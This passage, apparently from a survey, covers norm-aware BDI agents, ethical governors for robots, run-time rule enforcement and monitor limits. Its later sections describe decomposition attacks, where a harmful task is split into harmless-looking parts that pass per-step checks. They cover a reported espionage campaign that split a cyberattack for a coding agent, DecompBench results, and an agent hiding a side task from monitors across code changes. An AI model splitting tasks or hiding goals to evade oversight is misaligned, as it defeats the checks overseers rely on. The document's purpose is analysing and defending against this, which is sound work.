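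The paper compares three routes. The shortest crosses the zone, and the agent would take it if there were no norm. The longest avoids the zone. The third crosses part of the zone during the first ten steps and then stays outside it. The simulation of the shortest route ended in a violation, so the agent looked for alternatives and chose the third.

The researchers then changed the norm so that it applied only before step 10. The agent adapted without any change to its plans, waiting for six steps and then taking the shortest route, through the zone.

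The experiment demonstrates the mechanism in one small world. Hübner and colleagues show the routes in a drawing but don't give their lengths or the time the agent took to find them. They describe how the agent would handle the portal obligation but don't report a run that includes it, and they don't compare the agent with NBDI or ν-BDI. They call the scenario simple compared with real applications and plan to try the method on robots.

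### Complying by choosing the right moment

In both runs the agent complied by using the zone when the rule was not in force. Hübner and colleagues present this as an advantage because the agent arrives sooner. The search tests only for violations and does not look for gaps in rules, so crossing the zone at step 8 counts as no worse than going round it. The agent chooses to cross because that is closer to its original strategy.

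Whether the rule's author wanted this depends on why the rule exists. Suppose a city closes a zone to cars from five to seven in the evening. If the aim is to reduce rush-hour traffic, a driver who crosses at 4:45 or waits until seven does what the city wanted. If the aim is to protect children leaving a nearby school event, and five o'clock was only a guess at when they would come out, a driver who hurries through at 4:59 may defeat the purpose. The agent can't tell these cases apart, because the norm specifies the hours but not the reason.

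A designer could extend the hours to leave a margin, or make the agent prefer routes that avoid the zone altogether. Hübner and colleagues ask when it is better to avoid activating a norm and when to avoid the forbidden state, but in their experiment they judge this only by how short the route is.

### When the world changes by itself

The 2026 method assumes that the agent can observe the whole world, that each action has one certain result, and that nothing changes unless the agent changes it. These assumptions rule out some sensible behaviour. If the only suitable flight costs 620 euros, Dana's assistant should ask the manager for approval and wait for it before buying the ticket. But the simulated manager never replies, because only the assistant can change the simulated world. A designer could model approval as a result of asking, but the assistant would then predict that every request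 succeeds.

The agent also needs a model of the norm system. Hübner and colleagues point out that one is usually available, because the program that runs the norms can serve as the model. The norm model's predictions still depend on the model of the world, since events in the world switch norms on and off. The method also simulates one goal at a time, so it can miss a violation that arises only when the agent pursues two goals together.

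The 2025 experiments by Hübner and colleagues give some idea of what happens when the world does change by itself. The agent had to cross a grid in which walls appeared and disappeared at random. It assigned a probability to each predicted step, multiplied the probabilities, and stopped looking ahead when the product fell below a threshold. For example, if each step is 98% certain and the threshold is 0.9, the agent can look five steps ahead but not six.

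With that threshold, the agent crossed the grid in only 30% of runs when a wall changed in about one cycle out of ten, because it often used up its computing allowance searching for detours. It succeeded more often when walls changed in more than half the cycles, because it could foresee so little that it rarely searched. Instead, when its preferred move was blocked, it acted at random until the way cleared. Lower thresholds worked better in the slowly changing grid, where the researchers recommend about 0.3.

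A random move in a maze wastes a little time, but it may break a norm if the agent is next to a restricted zone. An agent that had to respect norms would need a safer fallback, such as standing still, and even that would fail if the agent were already in the zone when the norm began. The 2025 experiments included no norms and the 2026 experiment had no random changes, so neither shows how many violations the agent would miss with an imperfect model.

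### The plan library as a safety boundary

The agent could find more ways to comply if it could write new plans. Hübner and colleagues rule this out for safety because they worry that new plans would cause unexpected behaviour. They assume that developers write and verify the plans in advance, so the library limits what the agent can do. Earlier, designers working with BDI languages often preferred plan libraries to automated planners because the libraries took less computation, as Meneguzzi and de Silva (2013) explain in *Planning in BDI agents*.

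A library gives more protection when its plans are larger. If Dana's assistant can only "book a train", "book a flight" and "ask for approval", no combination of these plans will get it into the manager's account, but some combination of "click on a link" and "type some text" might. The grid agent is much more like the second case because its plans are single moves. Hübner and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that an agent with all eight directions to choose from can produce every possible behaviour, so only the norm keeps it out of the traffic zone.

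The 2025 version also turns each detour it finds into a plan and adds that plan to the library as the preferred option. The moves in the plan are all familiar, but no developer has reviewed the sequence. If verification is the reason for trusting the library, adding unreviewed plans weakens that reason.

Larger plans would give a firmer boundary but leave the agent with fewer alternatives, so it would have to drop some goals that it could have reached without breaking a norm.

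### Planners that take norms into account

An agent can also use a planner, which builds a plan out of individual actions, instead of choosing a plan from a library. *Introducing Norms into Practical Reasoning Agents* (Panagiotidi, 2014) builds norms into planning in two ways. One turns each norm into a constraint on the sequence of states that a plan passes through. The other adds the norms to the planner's description of the world, alongside the available actions. Either way, the planner can account for a forbidden route while it is still building the plan. Panagiotidi applied both methods to a pizza delivery agent that must follow traffic rules, and connected the planner to an existing BDI platform.

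Panagiotidi's agent can violate norms, and some violations create a duty to repair the damage. The argument for allowing violations is that a rule may be wrong for the situation. For example, firefighters may have a rule to call for reinforcements before entering a burning building, but following the rule could be a mistake if the nearest fire station is far away.

In *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017) also let the agent consider plans that break norms. Each plan earns points for the goals it achieves and loses points for its violations. In their earthquake example, running a hospital is worth 25 points and organising a camp for survivors is worth 18. The hospital needs a water supply, but the agent has a duty to stop distributing water if it detects poison. A plan that violates this duty loses 10 points.

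Suppose stopping the water would prevent the hospital from opening. A plan that achieves both goals but violates the duty would score 25 + 18 − 10 = 33, while a plan that complies and only organises the camp would score 18, so the agent would keep distributing poisoned water. A high enough penalty would change the decision, but the designer would have to anticipate the problem when setting it. Hübner and colleagues' agent would reject the hospital plan regardless of the hospital's value.

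In *The Goal after Tomorrow*, Pardo and Straßer argue that an agent may commit foreseeable norm violations if it revises its goals only while acting, even when it carries out just part of a plan. Their system therefore reasons about goals during planning. Its purpose is similar to that of Hübner and colleagues' method.

According to *Planning in a Normative System* (2017), a planner gives an agent more freedom to reach its goals than a plan library does, but makes the consequences for norms much harder to compute. In *Generalised BDI Planning* (2025), Meneguzzi, Pereira and Oren design a BDI agent around a planner and call the design a radical departure from existing ones.

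That freedom also makes a missing norm more dangerous. Suppose the employer forgot to forbid using other people's accounts. An assistant with a library of ordinary booking plans still couldn't log in as the manager, but an assistant with a planner could work out that doing so would get the fare approved, and the plan would break none of its norms.

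## What have ethical governors shown?

A designer who doesn't trust an agent's planner can add an ethical governor, a separate component that can veto or replace actions that break ethical rules. The governor needs access to the planner's proposals but not to its inner workings, so in principle the same governor could supervise a plan library, an automated planner or a language model. Most governors so far have supervised robots. Some of their builders have run trials and reported the counts, which are missing from the work on NBDI and ν-BDI.

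### Arkin's governor for armed robots

*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) traces the first working system to Ronald Arkin's laboratory at Georgia Tech, which presented a governor for autonomous weapons in 2009. It is named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. Arkin hypothesized that armed robots could eventually behave more humanely than human soldiers.

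Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe the governor as largely a bolt-on part between the robot's control system and its actuators, the parts that move the robot and fire its weapons. When the control system proposes to fire, the governor turns sensor data and mission information into logical statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark". It then applies a set of constraints. The prohibitions come from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement, the orders that govern the use of force on a particular mission. The obligations come only from the rules of engagement. The test has four steps:

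1. The governor checks that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty.
2. It checks every active prohibition. If the attack would break one, the governor blocks it and tells the planner and the human operator which constraint was responsible.
3. It checks the obligations. At least one must require the attack, or the governor blocks it.
4. It calculates proportionality. It searches through weapons, targeting patterns and release positions for a combination that is likely to destroy the target and does little harm to civilians. The more important the target is to the mission, the more harm the governor accepts. If no combination is acceptable, it blocks the attack.

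The third step in Arkin's governor treats an obligation as one more condition on an attack that the control system has already proposed, whereas an obligation in Normative AgentSpeak(L) gives the agent something to do. If the control system never proposes an action that the rules require, the governor has nothing to examine and the obligation goes unmet.

Arkin's group tested a prototype on a simulated armed drone whose control system tried to attack every enemy it identified. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral. They were inside an area where the drone had permission to attack, but a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocked the attack. In another, an enemy convoy was close to a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. No prohibition ruled out an attack, and the rules of engagement required one. The governor rejected weapon release positions that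 would damage the hospital or the flats, and chose one that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

The taxi case shows how much the outcome depends on the order of the search. The prototype tries the most effective weapon first, here a 500-pound bomb, and moves to a weaker one only if it finds no acceptable way to use the first. So it minimised the harm from the bomb but didn't check whether one of the drone's smaller missiles would have spared the taxi. A missile would also have been much less likely to destroy the convoy, and the prototype had no step for weighing the risk to the taxi against the chance of destroying the convoy.

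These scenarios show that the rules produce the intended decision when the governor has the right facts. Dennis and Fisher point out that the researchers supplied those facts in each scenario. Arkin and colleagues assumed that a robot could tell combatants from civilians, which they acknowledged was not yet possible in most situations. The scenarios don't show how often a real drone would mistake a funeral for a military gathering, or how many lawful missions the governor would stop.

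The governor also judges each proposed attack independently of earlier ones. Arkin and colleagues added a second component so that the robot could respond to its own mistakes. It keeps a running score that they call guilt. After an attack, the robot compares the damage it predicted with the damage it observed, and adds to the score if the damage was worse than expected. As the score rises, the robot loses access to its weapons, starting with the most destructive, and only an operator can lower the score during a mission. In a simulated mission, the robot predicted that bombing a target would cause no civilian harm, but the attack killed two civilians and badly damaged a building, so its score rose. The designers chose the weights and thresholds arbitrarily, as a proof of concept. The score lets past attacks restrict later ones, but it rises only after harm has occurred.

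### A governor for conversations

Arkin and colleagues believed that the design would also work in homes and hospitals. Shim and Arkin adapted it for people with Parkinson's disease in *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*. The disease can weaken control of the face, so a patient may feel strong emotions without showing them. Caregivers misread the blank expression, and the relationship suffers. Shim and Arkin proposed a robot that would sit in on conversations between patient and caregiver and step in when either person's dignity was at risk.

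This governor supervises people instead of a planner, so a veto would not work. The military version only decided whether to permit an attack. The new version has if-then rules, each of which triggers its own kind of intervention. Four are prohibitions against yelling, foul language, interrupting and withdrawing from the conversation. The other two are obligations to stay until the end of the session and to keep everyone safe.

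Each rule must be defined by something the robot's sensors can measure. To detect yelling, the robot measures the patient's average volume in the first few minutes, then looks for speech that stays well above it for some time. To detect a patient leaving early, it uses a pressure sensor in the seat, and waits before reacting because a patient who shifts position may briefly seem to have left. An "uh-huh" while the caregiver is talking doesn't count as an interruption. Shim and Arkin left the volume and time thresholds for yelling to be set by experiment.

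The first five rules cover only misbehaviour by the patient, although the aim is to protect both people. A caregiver who shouted at a patient would break none of them, and would trigger the sixth only if the robot recognised the shouting as a safety risk.

According to Shim's project page, *Intervening Ethical Governor*, the researchers put the governor on a humanoid robot and recorded simulated interventions. They then showed the videos to people aged 60 or older and asked whether the robot had responded appropriately. Such interviews can show that an intervention seems rude or badly timed, but not whether the robot would improve a real patient's care or how often it would interrupt a conversation that was going well.

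### Winfield's consequence engine

Alan Winfield's group in Bristol built a governor that predicts the results of actions instead of checking the actions against a list of rules. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) call it a consequence engine in *Towards an Ethical Robot*. It simulates each action the robot could take next, along with what nearby robots or people would do, and scores the danger to everyone involved.

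In one example, a robot and a person are both heading for a hole in the ground. The robot has four possible actions, whose outcomes are scored from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person |
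| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it chooses the action that is least dangerous to the person. Here, it moves ahead and to the right and collides with the person, which keeps them out of the hole. A governor that only vetoed collisions would have let the person fall. The engine also scores standing still like any other action, so it can detect harm that the robot would allow by doing nothing.

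The researchers tested the engine on small wheeled robots, with a second robot in place of the person and a virtual hole that only the first robot could detect. The engine ran every half second. Its simulator was about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate about 300 seconds of movement per cycle. That was enough to simulate 30 actions for ten seconds each, and the engine used a grid of 30 points that the robot could move to.

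The robot depended on a laptop to run the simulation and on a motion-tracking system in the room to supply everyone's position. The researchers had also programmed the model of the room in advance, so the robot could not have responded to a new obstacle or a second hole.

On its own, the robot avoided the hole in every run. When the second robot headed for the hole, the first left its route, moved into the second's path, made it turn away, and then continued to its destination. This also worked in every run.

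The researchers then added a third robot, so that two were heading for the hole at once from the same distance. Winfield reports in Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014) that in 33 runs, the ethical robot saved one of the others 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times (42%), although it had time to save at least one.

Videos of the runs showed the robot starting towards one robot, detecting the danger to the other, turning round and reaching neither in time. The successes depended partly on luck. The robots never started in quite the same positions or at quite the same moment, so the engine sometimes detected one danger first, and the robot had already committed to that rescue by the time the second danger appeared.

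Winfield's team had left out a rule for breaking ties, partly because they thought ethicists should decide whom to save. But a robot can stop dithering without a theory of whom to save if it sticks with its choice, as a BDI agent does with an intention. The consequence engine chose again every half second without regard to its previous choice. Other agents with a memoryless check could also dither if the check keeps changing which option it favours while the agent is partway through one.

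### SLEEC@run.time: rules with exceptions

A more recent system goes back to explicit rules. SLEEC stands for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. A SLEEC rule has a default response followed by exceptions, each with a response of its own. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, built a program called SLEEC@run.time that applies such rules while a robot is working. Their example is a robot that helps people with diabetes exercise and keep to a diet in a rehabilitation centre. One of its nine rules goes roughly like this:

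- If the patient is not exercising, show the next exercise after one minute,
- unless the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, in which case encourage the patient,
- unless the robot has already done so, in which case ask the patient for input on the screen,
- unless the exercises have caused a physical problem, in which case suspend the session and alert a nurse.

SLEEC@run.time repeatedly reads the robot's sensors, translates the readings into conditions such as "the patient is not exercising", finds the response that the rules require and sends it to the robot as a task. That task overrides whatever the robot had planned. Unlike Arkin's governor, which mostly forbids actions, SLEEC@run.time assigns them. The rules are in a separate file, so people can change them without reprogramming the robot.

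De Sanctis and colleagues ran 750 test cases with random combinations of conditions, and the program chose the expected response every time. It took 76 milliseconds on average and never more than 104. In further tests with artificial rule sets, the time spent evaluating rules grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but stayed short for sets as large as those published so far.

A perfect score here shows only that the program follows its rules, because the researchers derived the expected responses from those same rules, whether or not the rules are good. In the exercise rule, the program considers each exception only if the one before it applies. Suppose a patient hurts herself halfway through her first set and stops. She has done too few repetitions and the robot has not yet encouraged her, so the rule requires it to do so, and a test would count that as correct. De Sanctis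 and colleagues chose this order to avoid needless interruptions, and think the robot's ordinary program should handle severe physical problems.

The researchers sought outside opinions on the rules from four academics who had published on SLEEC and worked in computing-related fields. These interviews led to several corrections and three additional rules, but a nurse or a patient might have raised different problems. The test cases also used simulated perception, in which a program supplied the conditions. The researchers demonstrated only the exercise rule on a real humanoid robot, and that version did not yet support time limits such as the one-minute wait.

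### GRACE: permitted types of behaviour

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, propose a governor that can contain almost any kind of agent, including one that runs on a language model. They object to designs in which a single system learns both how to reach its goals and which limits to respect, because nobody can then inspect or correct the limits separately. GRACE divides the work among three modules:

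- The moral module works out which types of behaviour are permitted in the current situation, such as "protect this information" or "report the risk of harm". It uses explicit rules, each of which links a reason to a type of behaviour, and priorities that settle some conflicts between them.
- The decision module contains the original agent. It receives the list of permitted types and chooses a specific action, such as sending a message or calling a number.
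- The guard checks that the action belongs to a permitted type. If it doesn't, the guard blocks it and can ask the decision module to choose again.

A moral advisor outside the system, who may be a person or a committee, reviews the agent's behaviour and supplies corrections with reasons.

Jahn and colleagues give the example of an imaginary therapy assistant that starts with two rules, to protect private data and to follow the patient's wishes. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is private, so the moral module permits only behaviour that protects it. The assistant can't alert anyone without revealing where he is, so it does nothing, and the guard approves. The advisor then objects that the assistant should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The moral module adds this as a third rule and ranks it above privacy.

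Next, the patient sends the same message but asks the assistant not to intervene. The new rule outranks privacy, but nobody has ranked it against the patient's wishes. The moral module therefore permits both reporting the risk and respecting his request, and leaves the choice to the decision module. If the assistant decides to make a call, the guard can check that the number belongs to an emergency service, but it will also approve a decision to stay silent.

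The example shows that an advisor can correct the system one case at a time, but the advisor notices the missing rule only after the assistant has failed a patient in danger. The correction also doesn't cover the next case, which differs by a single sentence. A designer could reduce the risk by working through many imaginary cases before anyone uses the assistant.

The case is a worked example, not an experiment. Jahn and colleagues mention two proof-of-concept implementations, one for an agent trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) and one for language models. They are still developing the full system and plan to measure how much it reduces useful performance and adds to computing time, how reliably the agent follows its norms, and how well it uses advice from real people.

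### Objections to a separate governor

The quality of a governor's information limits how well it can work. Arkin's prototype received its facts from the scenario, Winfield's robot from a tracking system, and SLEEC@run.time from a test program. Dennis and Fisher found that the systems they surveyed similarly used very simple methods to interpret evidence or had it supplied in a convenient form.

A check on an agent's plans can also fail because the plans are mislabelled. Dennis and Fisher describe ETHAN, a BDI agent for unmanned aircraft that chooses among plans from a separate planner. The planner labels each plan with the ethical principles it would violate, such as not colliding with people, and ETHAN ranks the plans by how serious those violations are. Its designers used model checking, an automated search through a program's possible behaviours, to verify that ETHAN violates a principle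 only if every other option is worse. This guarantee depends on the labels being correct. If the planner fails to label a plan that could cause a collision, ETHAN may choose it and still satisfy every property its designers verified.

One reply is to make the governor cautious. Arkin's governor blocks an attack if the robot isn't sure enough of its target, and the robot can then gather more information. This helps only if the robot's confidence is accurate, since the check won't stop an attack when the robot is confident but wrong. Dennis and Fisher instead suggest a design in which several specialised programs assess evidence about safety, privacy and other concerns, and a central arbiter makes the decision. Engineers can then check the arbiter's reasoning separately from the accuracy of the evidence. This makes it easier to find which part failed, though the evidence still has to be right.

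Another weakness is that a veto leaves the goal in place. If a governor stops Dana's assistant from clicking the login button on the manager's account, the assistant still has the subgoal "log in as the manager". It may then request a password reset or look for a saved password, and the governor has to recognise each attempt as a new violation. Arkin's governor reports the broken constraint so that the planner can replan, but the planner still tries to complete the same mission.

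Dennis and Fisher note that most of the systems they surveyed only veto or rank options, and argue that an ethical system should also be able to suggest alternatives. Winfield's engine and SLEEC@run.time do this to some extent, since both can make a robot do something it hadn't planned. But they change the robot's next action without changing its goal. After rescuing another robot, Winfield's robot continues to its original destination. That is fine for a harmless goal, but if the goal itself is the problem, the governor has to keep intervening.

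Separation does make a governor easier to verify. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), Dennis, Fisher and Winfield implemented a consequence engine and formally verified it in a scenario much like the one with the hole. They first replaced the numerical scores with logical comparisons of how bad each outcome was and who would suffer it, so their result applies to a simplified version of the engine. They left tests on physical robots to future work. Even so, verifying a small set of comparisons is far more practical than verifying everything a robot might do.

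The same separation makes a governor easier to remove or alter. Winfield's robot works normally without its consequence engine, so anyone who can switch the engine off has a working robot with no ethics. A small change can be worse than removal. In a later experiment, a robot predicted which of two buttons a player was about to press and, if it was the wrong one, waved its arms to point out the right one. The researchers made the robot competitive, and then aggressive, by changing a single line of code, because the predictions it used to help people could also be used to harm them.

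Designers can restrict who makes such changes. In Arkin's design, two people must approve changes to the constraints that encode the laws of war, although operators can override constraints during a mission. Building the norms into the planner wouldn't remove the problem, since someone could alter the planner too, and the change might be harder to spot. A separate governor at least gives security staff one component to lock and inspect. De Sanctis and colleagues present the ability to update rules while the robot is running as an advantage, but an attacker could also use it.

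A governor attached to one agent may also miss harm that several agents cause together. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) points out that existing governors typically cover a single agent or a small team, and proposes adding terms for the risks from interactions between agents.

### From actions to subgoals

Most of these governors judge actions, so their results support subgoal checks only indirectly. They show that a separate component can apply explicit rules quickly and consistently when someone supplies the right facts, but not that it could do the same with a subgoal. Winfield's engine can simulate a move to a point on a grid, but it couldn't simulate "Dana has a ticket" until the assistant had chosen a way to get one. The policy engines that check an LLM agent's tool calls have the same limitation.

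ETHAN comes nearer to checking subgoals because it judges a whole plan before the aircraft carries it out, but it checks the plan, not each subgoal. GRACE comes closest. Its moral module deals with types of behaviour, which are about as general as subgoals, before the decision module picks an action. With GRACE around it, Dana's assistant could learn that "ask the manager for approval" is permitted and "use another person's account" is not, before it plans any clicks.

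GRACE still differs from a subgoal check in that it specifies in advance which types of behaviour the agent may choose from, rather than testing what the agent proposes. An agent inside GRACE could privately adopt the subgoal "log in as the manager", and the guard would intervene only when an action revealed it. The guard would also have to determine whether that action belonged to a permitted type, which is often hard to tell from a single click. A designer could partly address this by requiring the decision module to declare each subgoal and having the moral module check it. Jahn and colleagues don't describe such a step, and they have not yet published measurements of how well the existing three modules work together.

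## Why can every subgoal pass while the whole plan does harm?

Suppose Dana's assistant declares every subgoal, and a check correctly tests each one against norm n1, the 500-euro limit on tickets for unapproved trips. The 620-euro flight is a return flight, and the airline also sells each direction separately for 310 euros. The assistant posts the subgoals "buy the outward ticket for 310 euros" and "buy the return ticket for 310 euros". Both comply with n1, so both pass, but the employer still pays 620 euros for an unapproved trip.

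Rewriting the norm to limit each trip's total wouldn't help on its own. When a memoryless check evaluates the second purchase, it has no record of the first, so it can't calculate the total.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, give a formal definition of the problem. Let h be a harmful outcome, and let q1, …, qk be the parts of a task. Then:

- q1, …, qk together achieve h, and
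- no single qi achieves h.

They use the conditions to define a decomposition attack, in which a user deliberately splits a harmful task. The two tickets also meet these conditions, with k = 2, even though there is no attacker.

The definition concerns only what the parts achieve. "Log in as the manager" may do no harm by itself, but it looks suspicious, so a subgoal check can catch it. Plans are harder to catch when people also do each part for ordinary reasons, because a check that blocks the part also blocks its ordinary uses.

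### Two files and one stored fact

A memoryless check cannot enforce a conflict-of-interest rule that depends on earlier actions. For example, an adviser whose firm serves two competing clients, A and B, may read either client's file, but once she has read one, she may not read the other.

The answer of a memoryless check depends only on which file she asks for, so there are just four possible checks:

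| Request for A's file | Request for B's file | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Allow | She can read both, which breaks the rule |
| Allow | Block | She can never work for B |
| Block | Allow | She can never work for A |
| Block | Block | She can't work for either |

If the firm has to treat its clients alike, it must either allow both files or ban both. The request "read B's file" is the same whether or not she has already read A's, so even a perfect check of single requests has to give the same answer in both cases.

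The check can solve the problem by storing one fact, which is the client her first request concerned. It allows that request and then allows only requests for the same client's file. She can never read both files, and the check still allows every request that the rule permits.

In *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, Fong (2004) gives a version for many clients. The check records which files each adviser has opened, but not in what order. It lets her open a new file if she has already opened one from the same company, or if that company doesn't compete with any company whose files she has opened.

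For the two tickets, the stored fact is the total spent on the trip so far. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) describes a similar rule that limits how much a payment assistant may transfer to any one recipient in a day. The check keeps a running total for each recipient and day, and adds each proposed transfer to it before deciding whether to allow it.

### Which rules can a run-time check enforce?

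Memory solves these examples, but some rules are out of reach however much a check stores. In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a mechanism can enforce if it only follows a program's steps and stops the program just before a violation. Such a rule must meet three conditions:

1. It applies to each run separately, without comparing one run with another.
2. Nothing that happens later can put right a run that has broken it.
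3. Every violation occurs by some definite step.

Computer scientists call a rule of this kind a safety property, which is narrower than safety in the everyday sense. Schneider's simplest example is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The check needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and blocks messages in the second. The conflict-of-interest rule and the spending limit are safety properties too.

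No one can ever establish that an agent has broken a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation, because the confirmation could still come. Ray shows why a check on the agent's tool calls can't enforce this rule. The check can't take back a payment that has gone out, and blocking all payments would also stop those that someone was going to confirm.

Even some safety properties cannot be enforced this way. Schneider's example is a limit, in seconds, on how long a user may wait for a resource. The mechanism can stop the program, but time still passes, so it cannot keep the wait within the limit.

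Fong ranked monitors by how much of the past they keep, from nothing, to the set of past events, to the full history. Keeping more information lets a monitor enforce more rules. For example, suppose a manager approves Dana's trip and then withdraws the approval. The set of past events would be the same if the manager had withdrawn an approval and then granted a new one, so a monitor that stores only the set can't determine whether the trip is approved now. It could if it deleted the old entry whenever the manager changed the decision.

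Another of Fong's results is directly relevant to BDI agents. Some programming platforms base access decisions on the stack of procedures a program has started but not finished. Such a check can enforce "don't do b while a is under way", but not "don't do b once a has happened", because a leaves the stack when it finishes. A check that stores the set of past events can enforce the second rule but not the first.

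A BDI agent's intention is also a stack, with the parent goals underneath the current subgoal. If the adviser were a BDI agent, "read A's file" would leave the stack as soon as it was done, so a subgoal check that received the whole stack would still let the agent read B's file next. A check may therefore need a record of the past as well as the parent goals.

Ray adapted this theory to tool-using agents. A check can enforce a safety property exactly when its kind of memory is enough to tell permitted histories from forbidden ones. This assumes that the check has the right facts. Adding up transfers is reliable, but a rule against emailing personal information to unapproved recipients requires judging what each email contains, and that judgement will sometimes be wrong.

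### Harm that shows only when runs are compared

Some rules fail Schneider's first condition because no single run shows a violation. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free, but not why the user is busy at other times. If the user has an ordinary meeting at a given time, the assistant offers slot 10. If the user has a confidential interview then, it offers slot 11. Both slots are free in both cases, so each offer is acceptable on its own, but someone who knows the pattern can infer the interview from the offer of slot 11.

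Pandey and colleagues turn this into a rule about pairs of runs. If two runs have the same task and the same free slots, the assistant must disclose the same things in both. A single run can't break this rule, because a violation requires two runs with different disclosures. So a monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't raise any alarm for this rule, however capable it is and however much of the run it stores.

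They also gave the example to nine language models, in 30 trials each. When the models judged one step at a time, eight approved every step. The ninth blocked a step in three trials, but it also blocked one harmless control. When the same models received both runs together, eight flagged the problem in all 30 trials and one flagged it in 17.

A designer can accept false alarms, compare runs, or test the agent offline with varied calendars. A designer can also prevent the leak without having to detect it. If the part of the assistant that writes the offer receives only a list of free and busy times, the reason for a meeting can't affect which slot it offers. This makes the assistant somewhat less useful if the reasons would have led to better suggestions.

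### How harmless answers add up

Sometimes the harm lies in what a person learns. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure it by how much more confident a person becomes in the answer to a forbidden question:

leakage = p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

Here p_before and p_after are the probabilities the person assigns to the right answer before and after talking to the model. Going from 10% to 90% gives 0.9 × ln 9, or about 2. Going from 0.1% to 0.9% is also a ninefold increase, but it gives only about 0.02 because the person is still far from knowing the answer.

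Suppose a check guarantees that no single answer leaks more than ε on average. Glukhov and colleagues prove that k answers then leak at most:

k × ε + a dependence term

The dependence term measures how much the answers reveal about each other to someone who already knows the secret. If it is zero, ten answers leak at most ten times as much as one. But it can be large. Suppose a colleague asks Dana's assistant for the total pay of a team of five, and later for the total pay of four of them. The colleague can learn little about the fifth person's salary from the first total and almost nothing from the second, but can subtract one from the other to get it exactly. Nearly all the leakage comes from combining the answers, so strictly limiting what each one leaks doesn't guarantee a strict limit on what they leak together.

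Glukhov and colleagues assume that a person can ask each question in a separate conversation, so a defence can't take earlier answers into account. Their proposed defence returns the model's real answer only some of the time, and a blank otherwise. Suppose a single answer could leak as much as the provider will accept in total, and a person may ask ten questions. Even if the dependence term is zero, the system can give a real answer only one time in ten. Honest users get the same blanks, and the paper proves that any defence which limits leakage in this way also limits how much they can learn.

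The researchers used multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge to compare split questions with a standard method of tricking a model into answering directly. The split questions leaked more on average and set off fewer safety filters, although one of the four differences in leakage could be due to chance.

### Who splits the task?

Whether a check can use the parent goal depends on who split the task and why.

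An outside user may keep the harmful goal private and give the agent only the parts, in which case no check inside the agent can test that goal. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) cites an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which attackers divided a cyberattack into subtasks for the programming agent Claude Code.

More capable models may make this kind of splitting more effective, because they give better answers to harmless-looking questions. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model with an ideal one that reproduces the answers implied by its training data. It proves that the two models' probabilities of harm from k combined answers differ by at most √(kΔ/2), where Δ measures how far the real model is from the ideal on such questions. With five questions and a Δ of 0.02, the difference is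 at most about 0.22. As a model improves, Δ shrinks and the model's risk approaches that of the ideal model, which is low if the data lacks the necessary pieces and may be high if it contains them. In tests with 600 harmful goals, larger models from two families tended to give answers that were more useful in combination than those of smaller models in the same family.

An agent's own planner may also split a task innocently. Dana's assistant might buy two tickets because the airline's website lists them separately. The parent goal is available in this case, since a BDI agent stores it in the intention and an LLM agent usually has the user's request in its input. The agent also has no reason to hide anything, so a designer can pass the parent goal and a list of earlier steps to the check and expect both to be accurate.

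Or the agent may search for a split that passes, even if it has no wish to deceive. If the check refuses the 620-euro ticket, a BDI agent will often try another plan, such as buying the two halves. The agent learns from each refusal what won't work, and if it keeps trying, it will tend to find whatever the check doesn't cover. Hübner and colleagues' agent also searches for a plan that passes, but it simulates the whole pursuit of a goal, so it would detect the second ticket if a norm limited total spending.

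A more capable agent could split a task deliberately and might also misreport its parent goal, so the check would have to verify that goal. Pramod and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hills and colleagues in which an agent spread a hidden side task over several proposed code changes. Monitors that simply received more history missed the side task, and only a monitor that tracked accumulating suspicion caught it.

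### What happens when an agent gets only the parts?

Kothamasu and colleagues built the benchmark DecompBench to measure how well LLM agents cope when an outside user has split the task. It has 253 harmful tasks in eight categories, set in a simulated office with databases, file storage and messaging. Each task is split into three to nine parts, six on average.

The researchers tested seven agents, which ran on models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each agent first received every task whole, then received the parts in order. The researchers cleared the conversation after each part, as if the requests came from different accounts. Only the agent's earlier changes to the office's files and databases carried over from one part to the next.

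| | Six agents, whole tasks | Six agents, split tasks | Qwen3-Coder-30B, whole tasks | Qwen3-Coder-30B, split tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 88.3–96.4% | 5.5–16.6% | 23.8% | 1.8% |
| Fully completed | At most 2.8% | 42.7–68.3% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

A split task counted as refused if the agent declined any part of it, so the agents had several chances to refuse each task, but they rarely did. When they failed to complete a split task, it was usually because they made mistakes. Refusals accounted for 2.8% to 32.1% of the failures, depending on the agent.

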